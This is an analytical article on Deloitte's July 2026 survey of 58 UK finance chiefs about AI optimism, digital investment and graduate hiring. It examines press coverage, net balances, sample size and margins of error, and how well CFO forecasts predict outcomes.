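# Deloitte's July 2026 survey of UK finance chiefs on AI investment and graduate hiring

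## The Deloitte CFO Survey and the UK economy in mid-2026

The accountancy and consulting firm Deloitte (2026) surveyed 58 chief financial officers of large UK companies in July 2026. They named company-wide cost control as the biggest constraint on their graduate hiring, ahead of artificial intelligence (AI) and outsourcing. Nearly all also expected UK businesses to spend more on digital technology, including AI, over the following year.

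Some press coverage combined the survey's answers on AI investment and graduate hiring into one story. International Business Times UK's *UK CFOs Plan AI Spending Spree as Graduate Hiring Slows* (2026) said in its summary that finance chiefs were "prioritising AI investment over hiring new graduates". Reuters' *UK chief financial officers turn more hopeful about AI* (2026) did not mention graduates. How strongly the answers support the claim that finance chiefs were choosing AI over graduates depends partly on who responded and when, and the first half of 2026 was an unusual time to ask British companies about hiring.

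### Finance chiefs and graduate intakes

A chief financial officer (CFO) is the executive in charge of a company's budget, funding and financial reporting. The CFO advises the board on how much to borrow and how much cash to hold, and usually has a large say in which projects get money and which departments must spend less. CFOs therefore have more direct knowledge of spending limits than of graduate hiring. They typically set or approve the total staff budget, while the human resources department and the managers who will employ the graduates work out how many to hire within it.

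Large British employers tend to recruit graduates in a yearly intake, often through a graduate scheme. Many advertise in the autumn, interview over the winter and have their recruits start the following summer or autumn, so they have to settle the rough size of an intake about a year before anyone begins work. A graduate who started in September 2026 had probably applied in the autumn of 2025. Companies do trim intakes at the last minute, but much of the effect of a budget cut in March 2026 would fall on the 2027 intake. The July survey asked CFOs about both the past twelve months and the next twelve, and companies made the hiring decisions for those two periods in quite different conditions.

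### How the survey works

Deloitte (2026) has run its CFO Survey every quarter since 2007, and the July 2026 edition was the 76th. The respondents are CFOs and group finance directors of major companies in the UK. In July, 10 of the 58 respondents came from companies in the FTSE 100 (the hundred most valuable companies on the London Stock Exchange) and 21 from companies in the FTSE 250 (the next 250). The other 27 worked for smaller listed companies, large private companies or the UK subsidiaries of groups listed abroad. The survey does not cover small firms and public bodies, which also hire graduates.

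Deloitte labels each edition by quarter, but the labels do not always match the survey dates. The "Q2 2026" survey ran from 1 to 13 July, at the start of the third quarter. The "Q1" survey before it ran in the second half of March.

Deloitte repeats many of the survey's questions in every edition, which allows comparisons over the years, and changes others. According to *Growing AI optimism among CFOs*, by Debapratim De, Deloitte's chief economist in the UK, the added questions included one on what was driving demand for graduates. In an earlier edition, Deloitte (2024) asked CFOs about the financial prospects and priorities of their own businesses, but asked what they expected of profit margins at UK companies in general. The survey's regular hiring forecast also covers UK companies in general, so a CFO can predict falling recruitment across the country without planning any cut at their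 own company.

Deloitte reports many of the answers as net balances, a format that central banks also use in their surveys. A net balance is the share of respondents giving one answer minus the share giving the opposite answer. If 50 out of 100 CFOs expect hiring to fall, 20 expect it to rise and 30 expect no change, the net balance is 30% expecting a fall. The result would be the same if 30 expected a fall and the other 70 expected no change. A net balance also doesn't measure the size of a change, so a CFO who expects to hire one fewer graduate counts the same as one who expects the whole graduate scheme to end.

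In a gloomy quarter, the optimism figure is negative but the hiring figure is large and positive. Deloitte calculates optimism by subtracting the pessimists from the optimists, but for hiring it has lately given the net share who expect a fall.

### The Iran war and the March 2026 survey

At the end of 2025 British finance chiefs were cautious but not alarmed. Deloitte's *UK CFOs upbeat on tech investment and potential for AI* put confidence at net -13% in December, below its long-run average but better than a year earlier. Of the 55 respondents, 38% rated external financial and economic uncertainty as high or very high, the lowest share in over a year. The share who called capital spending a strong priority had risen to 17%, the highest in two and a half years.

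War then broke out between Iran and the US and Israel, and energy prices jumped. Brent crude, the international benchmark for oil, averaged $64 a barrel in the run-up to the February edition of the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) and $100 in the run-up to the April edition.

Deloitte's next survey ran from 16 to 30 March, and 79 CFOs took part. Deloitte's *UK finance leaders’ confidence drops as geopolitical risk dominates agenda* (2026) reported that confidence had fallen to net -57%, which Reuters noted was the lowest reading since the first quarter of 2020 (Bruce, 2026). A balance of -57% means that between 57% and 78% of respondents felt less optimistic about their own company's finances than they had three months earlier. The figure therefore shows how widely optimism had fallen since December, but gives little indication of how bad CFOs thought things were.

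About six in ten CFOs expressed significant concern about energy costs, and as many did about inflation and interest rates. CFOs expected inflation to be 3.6% in a year's time, the highest forecast since the third quarter of 2023. Ian Stewart, then Deloitte's UK chief economist, attributed the fall in confidence to the conflict and said CFOs had rarely been so focused on cost control in the previous 16 years.

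A net 79% of CFOs expected UK companies to cut hiring over the following twelve months, which Bruce reported as the highest share since the second quarter of 2020. Smaller net shares expected falls in discretionary spending (72%), which companies can postpone without stopping work, and in capital expenditure (46%), which covers equipment and other long-term investment. Net balances do not measure how large the cuts would be.

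The war does not explain all of this, since a net 55% already expected hiring to fall in December, before it began. The CFOs' forecast was also gloomier than recruiters' reports. A separate survey of recruitment companies, which Bruce compared with Deloitte's, found that the labour market was weak in March but had not deteriorated further. The two results are compatible, because recruiters were reporting on the past month, while CFOs were guessing how other companies would hire over the next year, amid frightening news. The net 79% is therefore better evidence of CFOs' mood than of job losses.

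### A partial recovery by July

By July the worst of the shock had passed. The table shows some of Deloitte's figures from three consecutive editions. The first three rows are average ratings of risks to business, from 0 to 100. The last two are the share of CFOs who called an aim a strong priority for their company over the next twelve months.

| | December 2025 | March 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
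| Geopolitical risk | 65 | 79 | 68 |
| Energy prices or supply | 47 | 70 | 60 |
| Weak UK productivity and competitiveness | 62 | 62 | 63 |
| Reducing costs | 51% | 68% | 53% |
| Increasing cash flow | 36% | 43% | 46% |

In July, 47% of CFOs rated uncertainty as high or very high. Deloitte described this as an easing and noted that it was below the average since the pandemic. It was still nine points above December's 38%, and above the long-term average, which Deloitte had given as 40% a year earlier. Deloitte also reported better confidence and a greater appetite for risk in its July announcement, but gave no figure for either. De attributed the improvement to a world economy that had so far weathered the war better than many had feared. But CFOs gave weak UK productivity and competitiveness its highest risk rating since Deloitte first asked about it in 2014.

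A broader survey was more negative. The Business Confidence Monitor of ICAEW, a professional body for chartered accountants, fell from -1.1 in the first quarter to -14.6 in the second, its lowest since late 2022, according to Jha (2026), in *UK business confidence drops to lowest level since late 2022*. The two surveys use different scales, so only the direction of change is comparable. Timing may explain part of the gap, because the ICAEW result was published by 3 July, when Deloitte had barely begun collecting answers.

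Timing also matters for Deloitte's own figures. The US and Iran had reached a memorandum of understanding, and energy prices around the start of July were low enough for the Bank of England to use them in the milder of its two alternative scenarios. The memorandum then collapsed. Brent crude was $84 on 28 July, compared with an average of $78 over the 15 working days to 20 July. In the Bank's minutes, *Bank Rate maintained at 3.75%* (2026), Megan Greene, a member of its rate-setting committee, warned that some recent forward-looking surveys had spanned both a peace deal and a conflict, which made it hard to separate signal from noise. Greene did not name Deloitte's survey, but her warning applies to it, because some of the optimism of early July may have reflected a temporary lull that ended within weeks.

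The domestic economy was soft but not collapsing. Inflation had fallen to 2.6% in June, still above the Bank's 2% target, and the Bank expected it to rise again as higher energy prices pushed up other prices. The committee voted six to three to hold its main interest rate at 3.75%, with the minority wanting an increase, so companies could not expect cheaper borrowing soon. Regular pay in the private sector grew by 2.9% in the three months to May. The Bank described the labour market as loose, meaning that employers had little trouble finding workers and didn't need to raise wages much to attract them.

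Official statistics in a July update from the CBI (2026), an employers' organisation, point the same way. Unemployment was 4.9% in the three months to May, lower than in the previous quarter but higher than a year earlier. The number of employees on company payrolls fell by 85,000, or 0.3%, between May 2025 and May 2026, and vacancies slipped to 712,000. These changes are small, but companies were adding few people, which tends to hurt first-time jobseekers more than people already in work. By October, Deloitte had published the next edition of its survey, with 66 respondents. That month, The Straits Times' *AI to cut headcount at more than half of British firms* (2026) reported that youth unemployment was at its highest in over a decade, while the economy was growing faster than its European peers.

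### Cost reduction and the "defensive" stance

Deloitte's 2024 report defines defensive aims as reducing costs, increasing cash flow and reducing leverage (paying down debt). Expansionary aims are introducing new products or entering new markets, buying other companies, and increasing capital expenditure. CFOs can rate any number of these aims a strong priority, so the percentages do not add up to 100. Deloitte averages the percentages within each group and compares the averages. Neither group includes an aim about staffing. A company can be defensive in this sense without cutting its graduate scheme, although wages are a large part of costs in many businesses and not hiring a graduate is easier than losing an existing employee.

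By this measure, CFOs were still defensive in July, but less so. Consultancy.uk's *CFOs more optimistic about AI’s impact on business performance* (2026) reports that the share who called cost reduction a strong priority fell from 68% in March to 53%. The share who said the same of new products and markets rose by 12 points to 37%, and of acquisitions by 5 points to 22%. Cost reduction was still the most common strong priority, followed by cash flow at 46%, slightly up from March.

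In December, before the war, cost reduction had been a strong priority for 51% of finance chiefs, and the July figure was almost back to that level. The war can explain the spike in March, but not why about half of finance chiefs put heavy weight on cutting costs in both December and July.

The emphasis on cost reduction goes back years. *CFOs hit pause on risk as global turmoil grows* (The CFO, 2025) put the share at 63% in March 2025, then the second-highest reading on record. Cost reduction also came first in the spring of 2024, when optimism was well above average. Deloitte titled its survey for the last quarter of 2018 "Cost is king", four years before ChatGPT appeared. But CFOs do not always put cost first. In 2021, as companies came out of the pandemic, editions of the survey had titles such as "Growth is the priority" and "Investment is the focus". That focus on growth and investment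 had not returned by the summer of 2026, when large employers were deciding how many graduates to recruit for the following year.

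## What the July 2026 survey asked and found

Some of the July questions were about the CFO's own company and others were about UK businesses in general. Some covered the past year, others the next year or the next five years. Deloitte reported the answers close together in its press announcement, so it is easy to combine two that describe different companies or periods. The table gives the main results on AI, investment, productivity and graduates.

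| Answer | Whose business | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| More optimistic about AI improving performance | The CFO's own | Past 12 months | 73% |
| Digital investment will rise | UK businesses | Next 12 months | 93% |
| Digital investment will rise | UK businesses | Next five years | 96% |
| Productivity will improve | Probably UK businesses | Next 12 months | 50% |
| Productivity will improve | Probably UK businesses | Next five years | 78% |
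| Cost control reduced graduate hiring | The CFO's own | Past 12 months | Net 62% |
| Cost control will reduce graduate hiring | The CFO's own | Next 12 months | Net 64% |
| AI will reduce graduate hiring | The CFO's own | Next 12 months | Net 47% |
| Outsourcing or offshoring will reduce graduate hiring | The CFO's own | Next 12 months | Net 33% |

Deloitte reported the graduate results as net balances and the other results as shares of respondents, so the 93% for investment and the net 64% for cost control are not directly comparable.

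### Optimism about AI

Deloitte asked CFOs whether they had grown more optimistic over the previous 12 months about AI improving their own business's performance. In July, 73% said they had, compared with 59% in December 2025 and 39% in the third quarter of 2024. De called the July figure the highest since Deloitte began asking the question in 2024. There are few earlier readings because Deloitte does not ask the question every quarter; in December, it gave the third quarter of 2024 as the previous reading.

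In its summary of the July results, Deloitte described the same 73% as "optimistic that AI will materially improve business performance", but the CFOs had answered a question about how their views had changed. The 73% would include a CFO who thought AI useless in July 2025 and had since decided that it might help a little, but not one who had been enthusiastic since 2023 and was no more so than a year earlier. The share of CFOs who were optimistic about AI could therefore have been higher or lower than 73%. Deloitte had worded its December summary more carefully, saying that 59% "have become more optimistic".

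The figures in the trend, 39%, 59% and 73%, also measure change: each is the share of CFOs whose opinion of AI had improved over the year before that survey. If the figure had dropped to 40% in July, two in five CFOs would still have become more optimistic during the year, and overall optimism might well have kept rising. The share of CFOs becoming more optimistic did rise across the three surveys. Since 73% is a clear majority, the typical respondent in July was more hopeful about AI than a year earlier. Deloitte did not say how many of the other 27% had become less optimistic and how many had not changed their views.

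None of this concerns staff. AI might improve a company's performance by increasing sales, reducing errors or letting it manage with fewer people, and a CFO could have had any of these in mind.

### Digital investment

The investment question was about "digital technology and assets", which covers more than AI. A new payroll system or better protection against hackers would presumably count too. Of the CFOs, 93% expected UK businesses to increase this investment over the next 12 months, and 96% over the next five years.

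The five-year figure was also 96% in December. It had almost no room to rise, so it can't show whether CFOs became keener on investment as they became more hopeful about AI. Deloitte's December announcement gave no one-year figure to compare with the 93%.

The question was about UK businesses in general, so the 93% could include CFOs who planned to freeze their own technology budgets. The answers also show only that CFOs expected a rise, not how large they expected it to be.

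The investment answers also cannot be used to check whether companies that spend more on technology hire fewer graduates. That would require comparing them with companies that do not spend more, but the answers are not about the respondents' own companies, and nearly all respondents gave the same answer.

### Productivity

Half of the CFOs expected productivity gains over the next 12 months, and 78% expected greater productivity and better business performance over the next five years. Deloitte did not specify whose productivity it meant, but it gave these figures straight after those for investment by UK businesses. The five-year figure was 77% in December, but Deloitte described it slightly differently then, referring to an increase in "productivity growth". That would mean productivity rising faster than before, while greater productivity only requires it to keep rising.

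Deloitte did not report that the CFOs themselves attributed the expected gains to AI. AI may have been the reason, and Deloitte suggested this when it introduced the one-year figure by noting that many companies were now well into their AI programmes.

Two of the published figures vary between accounts. *CFOs more optimistic about AI’s impact on business performance* gives the one-year investment figure as 91%, and De wrote that "nearly three-quarters" of CFOs expected better productivity within five years, while the announcement gives 78%. Both differences would disappear if the lower figures were net balances, which subtract the one or two CFOs who expected a fall, but this is only a guess. The differences are too small to affect the overall findings.

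The gap between investment and productivity is much larger. If 93% expected investment to rise within a year and only 50% expected productivity gains in that time, then at least 43% expected the spending without the gains. Many CFOs apparently thought this investment would take longer than a year to pay off. This matters for graduate hiring because AI that already did a good part of a graduate's work would normally raise productivity. A company might still hold back on recruitment because it expects the tools to have improved by the time a new intake arrives.

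### Graduate hiring

Deloitte asked CFOs whether each of a set of factors had increased or reduced graduate hiring in their own business over the past 12 months, and what effect they expected over the next 12. On balance, CFOs most often named "wider business impetus for cost control", meaning pressure across the company to hold down spending. A net 62% said it had reduced their graduate hiring in the past year, and a net 64% expected it to do so in the next. The two figures differ by about one CFO's answer, so respondents expected the pressure to remain about as widespread.

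For the next 12 months, AI came second at net 47%, and outsourcing or offshoring came third at net 33%. Deloitte's category covers both outsourcing, which passes work to another company, and offshoring, which moves work to another country, whether or not it stays within the company. For example, a bank that moves junior analysts' work to its own office in India is offshoring but not outsourcing.

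Deloitte used the figures for outsourcing and offshoring to explain its net balances. 37% of CFOs (about 21) expected these to reduce graduate hiring and 4% (about two) expected them to increase it, a difference of net 33%. The remaining 59% (about 35) gave neither answer, presumably because most of them expected no effect. So most CFOs did not expect outsourcing to reduce their graduate hiring, although Deloitte called it the third-biggest "dampener" of demand for graduates.

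The written definition beside this example contains a misprint. Deloitte wrote that it had subtracted the share of CFOs who expected a factor to increase hiring from the share who expected it to "increase hiring", which would always give zero. The example shows that the second "increase" should be "reduce".

Deloitte's announcement did not include the same breakdown for AI, and the net figure of 47% is compatible with quite different splits. If 4% of CFOs expected AI to increase graduate hiring, as with outsourcing, then 51% expected it to reduce hiring. If 15% expected an increase, 62% expected a reduction. Some CFOs may well have expected an increase, since a company could want more graduates who are used to working with AI, or more people to build and check its systems. The share who expected AI to reduce graduate hiring must lie between 47% and about 73%, so leaving out the word "net"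 and reporting that share as 47% gives the lowest possible figure. For cost control over the same period, the range is 64% to 82%.

Cost control was the "biggest" hindrance because it had the largest net balance, which does not measure how many jobs it removed. Suppose cost control cuts graduate schemes from 100 places to 95 at most companies, while AI cuts them from 100 to 60 at somewhat fewer. AI would then account for far more of the lost places but have a smaller net balance. CFOs judged each factor separately and could name several, and Deloitte ranked the factors by comparing their net balances.

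De put cost control ahead of AI for the past 12 months as well, but neither De's commentary nor the announcement gives AI's score for that period. The ranking shows only that it was below 62%. The exact score would show how quickly CFOs expected AI's effect on graduates to spread. A score of net 20% would mean they expected it to spread quickly, while net 45% would mean AI was already holding down intakes almost as widely as they expected it to in the year ahead.

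Deloitte also said that the factors it asked about "mostly" had a negative effect on graduate hiring. At least one may have had a positive effect, but the announcement names only cost control, AI and outsourcing. Without the full list, it is hard to tell how large any positive effect was.

The question was about the influence of each factor, not the total number of graduates hired. For example, a company that hired 100 graduates last year might have wanted 130 this year for a new division, until its finance department limited it to 110. Its CFO could truthfully answer that cost control had reduced graduate hiring, even though the company hired ten more graduates than the year before. Probably few companies were in that position in the summer of 2026, but the answers do not rule it out.

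The survey's regular hiring forecast would not settle the point because it is not about the CFOs' own companies. Deloitte's July announcement also includes no figure for it. The March forecast is a poor substitute because it dates from the worst of the energy shock.

### How the press reported the answers

Deloitte gave the graduate results little prominence, titling the survey "Growing AI optimism" and listing graduate hiring last among the four key findings on its survey page. Journalists working from this material chose different stories.

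Reuters reported on 20 July that finance chiefs had turned "more hopeful" about AI, which fits the survey question well. Later in the story, it followed Deloitte's summary and wrote that 73% "were optimistic" about AI improving their businesses' performance. The story covered neither investment nor graduates, so it could not have suggested a choice between the two.

A day later, International Business Times UK ran the headline "UK CFOs Plan AI Spending Spree as Graduate Hiring Slows Amid Cost Cuts". The part about graduate hiring and cost cuts is close to what CFOs said. However, they did not describe an AI "spending spree" of their own; they predicted investment by UK businesses in general, in a category wider than AI, and gave no amounts. The article's picture caption went further, saying that a "shift toward software over staff is already impacting graduate hiring". That may be true of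 some companies, but Deloitte's announcement gives no figure for AI's past effect, only one for cost control.

The Next Web's *UK finance chiefs are warming to AI* (2026) gave nearly the opposite account of spending, adding in its headline "even as they keep spending in check". Some of its evidence was sound, since CFOs still ranked cost reduction and cash as their top priorities. But the article took its investment and productivity figures from an earlier edition of the survey and added that few CFOs expected much of a gain within 12 months. In July half of them did, and 93% expected digital investment to rise over the same period. The article also said that AI sentiment had doubled in two years, but it was the share of CFOs whose view had improved over the previous year that had nearly doubled.

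Two outlets could describe the same CFOs differently, one as planning a spending spree and the other as reluctant to spend, because the announced results contain no AI budget that would contradict either description. A company's technology spending can rise while its total spending falls if the CFO cuts travel, consultants and recruitment but spends more on software.

Other coverage made smaller changes to the wording. Scottish Financial News' *CFO confidence in AI grows as firms plan digital investment* (2026) kept the word "net" for the cost-control figures, but reported that 78% of CFOs expected AI to deliver better productivity, although Deloitte had not attributed the gains in that figure to AI. *CFOs more optimistic about AI’s impact on business performance* turned the 73% into three-quarters of CFOs who expected AI to shield them from geopolitical troubles, a question that Deloitte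 does not appear to have asked. These changes are minor, but apart from The Next Web's line on spending, nearly all of them make AI more important than it was in the CFOs' answers.

### The "AI over graduates" reading

The survey gives some support to the idea that finance chiefs were choosing AI over graduates. At least 47% of them expected AI to reduce graduate hiring in their own business within a year, a large share given that half did not expect productivity gains that soon. Almost all of them also expected companies to spend more on digital technology, while cutting costs was still the most common strong priority. Companies that spend more on technology while cutting costs overall are choosing which spending to protect, and many of them apparently did not protect graduate recruitment.

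Cost control and AI may not be separate answers. A CFO who holds down recruitment partly to pay for software might put the effect under cost control, and Deloitte's ranking would then understate AI's part in it. This is a reasonable objection to treating the net 64% as unrelated to AI. But the ranking could also overstate AI's part, because a company that was going to shrink its intake anyway may find AI a more presentable reason than a tight budget.

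The results Deloitte announced don't show that companies are replacing graduate hiring with AI investment. In those results, CFOs did not rank AI against graduates, state how much they would spend on AI or say how many fewer graduates they would hire. Their answers on investment concerned UK businesses in general, while their answers on graduates concerned their own companies, so the results can't show a single company moving money from its graduate scheme to AI. CFOs also blamed general pressure on costs more often than AI for the problem in graduate hiring.

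To test it directly, Deloitte would have to ask each CFO how much the company budgets for AI, how many graduates it hired in each of its last two intakes, and whether it would have hired more if it had spent less on AI. Its October survey came a little closer by asking about headcount, which 52% of CFOs expected AI to reduce, The Straits Times reported. But headcount includes all employees, not just graduates.

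## How much weight the answers of 58 finance chiefs can bear

When 58 CFOs answer a question, each answer accounts for about 1.7 percentage points, so a result would move by almost nine points if five CFOs answered differently. Deloitte reported that 73% of CFOs had become more optimistic about AI, but 42 out of 58 would be 72% and 43 would be 74%. No whole number out of 57 gives 73% either, so at most 56 CFOs answered that question, unless Deloitte weighted the answers in a way it did not describe. By the same arithmetic, at least one CFO skipped the question about outsourcing and graduates, perhaps because their company does not hire graduates.

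### Who answered

The ten FTSE 100 respondents in July represented a tenth of the companies in that index, and the 21 from the FTSE 250 about a twelfth. They chose to take part. Deloitte invited CFOs to join its panel in its 2024 report, and the number who answer varies from quarter to quarter. Self-selection distorts the results if the CFOs who respond think differently from those who don't. A CFO who has just led a big AI project might be keen to answer a survey about AI, while one handling mass redundancies might not have the time. Nobody outside Deloitte can tell whether either happened, because the July announcement gives neither a response rate nor the respondents' industries.

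The survey used to attract many more respondents. It drew answers from 135 CFOs in June 2013, 132 just after the Brexit referendum (Stewart, De and Cole, 2016, *The Deloitte CFO Survey Q2 2016*) and 91 three years later (Stewart, De and colleagues, 2019, *Persistent uncertainty takes its toll*). The last column of the table gives the listed respondents' share of the total value of the UK stock market, where Deloitte reported it.

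| Survey | CFOs | From the FTSE 100 | From the FTSE 250 | Share of market value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2013 | 135 | 37 | – | 32% |
| June–July 2016 | 132 | 25 | 57 | 16% |
| September 2019 | 91 | 23 | 36 | 19% |
| March 2024 | 64 | 8 | 23 | 8% |
| December 2025 | 55 | 9 | 18 | 14% |
| March 2026 | 79 | 12 | 29 | – |
| July 2026 | 58 | 10 | 21 | – |

The combined market value of the listed companies surveyed depends heavily on a few very large ones. Deloitte put it at £389 billion for the 31 listed companies in the December 2025 survey, nearly twice the £201 billion for the 37 in March 2024. Higher share prices explain some of the difference, but probably not most of it.

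Deloitte's percentages, though, count each CFO once, whatever the size of the company. Suppose one bank takes 1,000 graduates a year and nine manufacturers take ten each. If AI leads the bank to halve its intake and has no effect on the manufacturers, only 10% of the CFOs will report a reduction, but 46% of the graduate places will have gone. The percentage can also overstate the loss of places, if many companies with tiny graduate schemes report cuts and the big recruiters do not.

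Some surveys deal with this by weighting the answers. *Expectations and Investment* (Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer, 2016) uses Duke University's survey of US finance chiefs, whose published averages give more weight to companies with more revenue. Revenue would be a poor weight for Deloitte's graduate question, since an oil trader can have huge sales and hardly any graduates. The size of each company's last graduate intake would work better.

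The respondents also change between editions. At least 21 of the 79 CFOs who answered in March did not answer in July, and some of July's respondents may not have answered in March. Part of any change in the results between the two surveys could therefore come from different people answering. Deloitte could check this by comparing only the CFOs who answered both times. Its records allow this, because Stewart and colleagues reported in 2019 that the Bank of England had used anonymised answers from the survey to follow individual CFOs over four consecutive quarters.

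The survey excludes small employers by design. Deloitte describes it as a survey of "major corporate users of capital", and its regular questions cover subjects such as valuations, credit and balance-sheet risk. Many of these questions would make little sense to a firm with 20 staff, which often has no CFO and seldom raises money from investors. Excluding such firms is sensible in a survey about corporate finance, but it is a drawback in one about graduate jobs, because small firms, schools and hospitals may face different pressures on recruitment.

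### Margins of error

Deloitte's announcements don't give the margin of error that pollsters usually attach to their results. Strictly, they couldn't, because a margin of error requires a probability sample, in which chance decides who takes part, according to the polling company Langer Research. A margin of error also doesn't cover problems such as the wording of questions or the omission of part of the population. The calculations that follow show how uncertain the July results would be if Deloitte had picked its respondents at random from a large population of similar CFOs, so they probably understate the real uncertainty.

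For a net balance, the usual formula for a single percentage does not work, because two percentages vary at once. Le, Diop and Al-Emadi (2013), in *Practical Guidance on Calculating Sampling Error in Election Polls*, faced the same problem with the gap between two candidates, and their solution carries over. Give each CFO a score of 1 for expecting a factor to reduce graduate hiring, -1 for expecting it to increase hiring, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the net balance. The squared score is 1 for every CFO who expects a change in either direction, so the average squared score is p₊ + p₋, where p₊ is the share expecting a reduction and p₋ the share expecting an increase. The variance of the scores is the average square minus the square of the average, and dividing by the number of respondents, n, gives the variance of the net balance:

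(p₊ + p₋ − (p₊ − p₋)²) / n

The margin of error, at the usual 95% level, is 1.96 times the square root of this.

For outsourcing and offshoring, Deloitte gave both percentages, 37% and 4%, which make a net balance of 33%. The formula gives (0.41 − 0.33²) / 58, or about 0.0052. The square root is 0.072 and the margin is 14 points, so the net balance could plausibly be anything from 19% to 47%. With 57 answers instead of 58, the margin is still about 14 points.

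The margin of error for AI depends on the percentages of CFOs who expected it to increase and to reduce their graduate hiring, which Deloitte did not publish. If no CFO expected an increase, the net 47% has a margin of 13 points. If every CFO expected either an increase or a reduction, the margin is 23 points. For cost control over the next 12 months, the margin is between 12 and 20 points. Both balances are well above zero even with the widest margin. A random sample with these results would be good evidence that more CFOs at large companies expected AI to reduce their graduate hiring than to increase it, but poor evidence of how many more.

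Comparisons over time are even less reliable, because both surveys have sampling error. The share of CFOs who had become more optimistic about AI rose 14 points, from 59% in December to 73% in July. The variance of each share is p(1 − p)/n, and for two separate samples the variances add up: (0.59 × 0.41)/55 + (0.73 × 0.27)/58 = 0.0078. That makes the margin of error 17 points, which is larger than the rise. A rise of 14 points is still the best estimate, but two random samples this small could differ by that much even if the share among all the CFOs they represent had not changed.

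The textbook method, as in Macmillan's *Comparing Two Proportions*, assumes that the two samples are independent, but some CFOs probably answered in both December and July. If they tended to give the same answer both times, the margin of error would be smaller. With 40 repeat respondents and a correlation of 0.5 between their answers, it would fall to about 14 points, roughly the size of the rise, so the result would still be borderline.

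The evidence for the longer trend is stronger. The share rose 34 points, from 39% in the third quarter of 2024 to 73% in July 2026, which would be well outside the margin of error even if only 40 CFOs had answered in 2024. The share calling cost reduction a strong priority fell 15 points, from 68% in March to 53% in July, but the margin of error for that change is about 16 points. This figure alone does not establish that CFOs became less defensive as the energy shock faded, though they may have.

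In the October edition, 52% of 66 CFOs, or about 34 people, expected AI to cut headcount. The Straits Times reported this in its headline as "more than half of British firms". The margin of error is 12 points either way, so the true share among large companies could well be below half.

### Cost control and AI as competing answers

Press coverage of the graduate results relied heavily on the order of the factors, with cost control at net 64% for the coming year and AI at net 47%. None of the formulas above can test whether this 17-point gap is more than chance. The formula for separate samples doesn't apply because the same CFOs judged both factors. The formula in Le and colleagues works for elections, where each voter picks one candidate, but a CFO could name both cost control and AI, and the gap's margin of error depends on how many did.

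If we assume for simplicity that no CFO expected either factor to increase graduate hiring, then 37 of the 58 named cost control and 27 named AI. The table shows the smallest and largest possible overlap between these two groups.

| | Most overlap | Least overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Named both | 27 | 6 |
| Named cost control only | 10 | 31 |
| Named AI only | 0 | 21 |
| Named neither | 21 | 0 |
| Gap between the two | 17 points ± 10 | 17 points ± 24 |

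Either column would produce the percentages that Deloitte published. In the first, cost control is clearly ahead, since ten CFOs named it without naming AI and none named AI without naming cost control. In the second, 31 CFOs named only cost control and 21 named only AI, a split that chance could easily produce. Deloitte has the individual answers and could settle this by publishing how many CFOs named both.

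The factors are also different kinds of thing, a problem that a larger sample would not solve. Cost control is a motive for hiring fewer graduates, while AI and outsourcing are ways of getting the work done without them.

A CFO can truthfully tick both cost control and AI as factors that reduced graduate hiring, so the same lost places can count towards both net balances. An insurer might normally hire 40 graduates a year, at a cost of £1.6 million. Its board tells the CFO to save £1.2 million, and the CFO cancels this year's intake. The claims department, which was expecting the graduates, spends £300,000 on an AI system that makes the first check of each claim, leaving a net saving of £1.3 million. Cost control reduced hiring because without the board's order the 40 graduates would have started. AI reduced it too, because without the system the claims department would have needed them and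 the CFO would have had to look for savings elsewhere. If the insurer had sent the claims to a contractor in Manila instead, the CFO could have ticked cost control and outsourcing.

Another CFO in the same position might think of the board's order and tick only cost control. This seems more likely than ticking only AI, since CFOs know budgets best. A head of recruitment at the same company might have answered differently.

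A company that uses AI to save money on graduates can tick both AI and cost control, while one that simply leaves the posts empty can tick only cost control. This made cost control likely to rank higher but did not guarantee it, because some companies with no savings target adopt AI to work faster or better and then find that they need fewer graduates. Cost control's lead therefore does not show that AI was the less important cause, and subtracting 47 from 64 does not measure cost-cutting without AI. Deloitte could have separated the two by asking first why a company cut its intake and then how it covered the work.

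### How well CFOs predict what happens

Most of the July results are forecasts, so their value also depends on how often CFOs are right. There is some encouraging evidence from the Duke survey, which asks CFOs by what percentage they expect their own company's earnings, capital spending and number of employees in the US, among other things, to change over the next 12 months. Gennaioli and colleagues combined the published averages with 1,133 individual forecasts from 2005 to 2012, which they matched to company accounts. When CFOs' forecasts of earnings growth rose by one percentage point, planned investment growth rose by about 0.6 points. Companies' actual spending also closely tracked their plans, so a CFO's account of their own company's investment plans is useful evidence.

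CFOs forecast profits less accurately. On average they expected earnings to grow by 7%, close to the actual 9%, but individual results varied far more than the forecasts. Excluding the top and bottom 5%, forecasts ranged from a fall of 25% to a rise of 30%, while actual changes ranged from a fall of 60% to a rise of 85%. Forecasts should vary less than results, because nobody can foresee every shock. But Gennaioli and colleagues could also predict the CFOs' errors from past profits and other public information, which would not have been possible if the CFOs had made full use of it. The pattern suggested CFOs tended to assume recent trends would continue. They might make the same mistake about AI after a year of rapid progress.

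Gennaioli and colleagues report that Ben-David, Graham and Harvey used matched answers from the same survey in 2013 to study how managers' miscalibration affects companies' financial policies. Miscalibrated managers misjudge how reliable their own forecasts are, typically by being too sure of them. Deloitte does not ask CFOs how sure they are of their answers on graduate hiring, so a guess about next year's intake counts the same as a firm decision.

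The US findings support only some of Deloitte's results. The Duke question is about the CFO's own company, so its record on investment does not show that the 93% who expected UK businesses to spend more on digital technology are likely to be right. Deloitte's graduate question is also about the CFO's own company, but Gennaioli and colleagues tested forecasts of investment, not hiring.

Deloitte's own survey provides a rough test of hiring forecasts. In the two weeks or so after the Brexit referendum in June 2016, it asked CFOs how leaving the EU would affect their own company over the next three years. Stewart and colleagues reported that 66% expected lower hiring and 58% lower capital spending. Three years later, Stewart and colleagues wrote that investment across the UK had slowed dramatically, as the CFOs had expected. But unemployment had fallen further, and pay was rising at its fastest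 rate in more than ten years.

This shows that when most CFOs expect one factor to reduce their hiring, their answers may reveal little about the job market. The CFOs may still have been right about their own companies, because large companies may have held back while smaller ones hired, and the question was about the effect of Brexit rather than total hiring. The July question about graduates has the same form, with cost control and AI in place of Brexit.

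In September 2019, 70% of CFOs expected UK companies to cut hiring over the following year and only 3% expected a rise. Stewart and colleagues predicted weaker job growth, but the pandemic began within months, so the prediction never got a fair test. Such forecasts may partly reflect the CFOs' mood. In the Bank of England's analysis of answers from 2010 to 2019, a net two-thirds or so of the CFOs who thought uncertainty was below normal expected UK companies to hire more. Among those who thought it was very high, a net majority expected companies to hire less. The averages combine good and bad years, so some of this difference reflects real changes in the economy.

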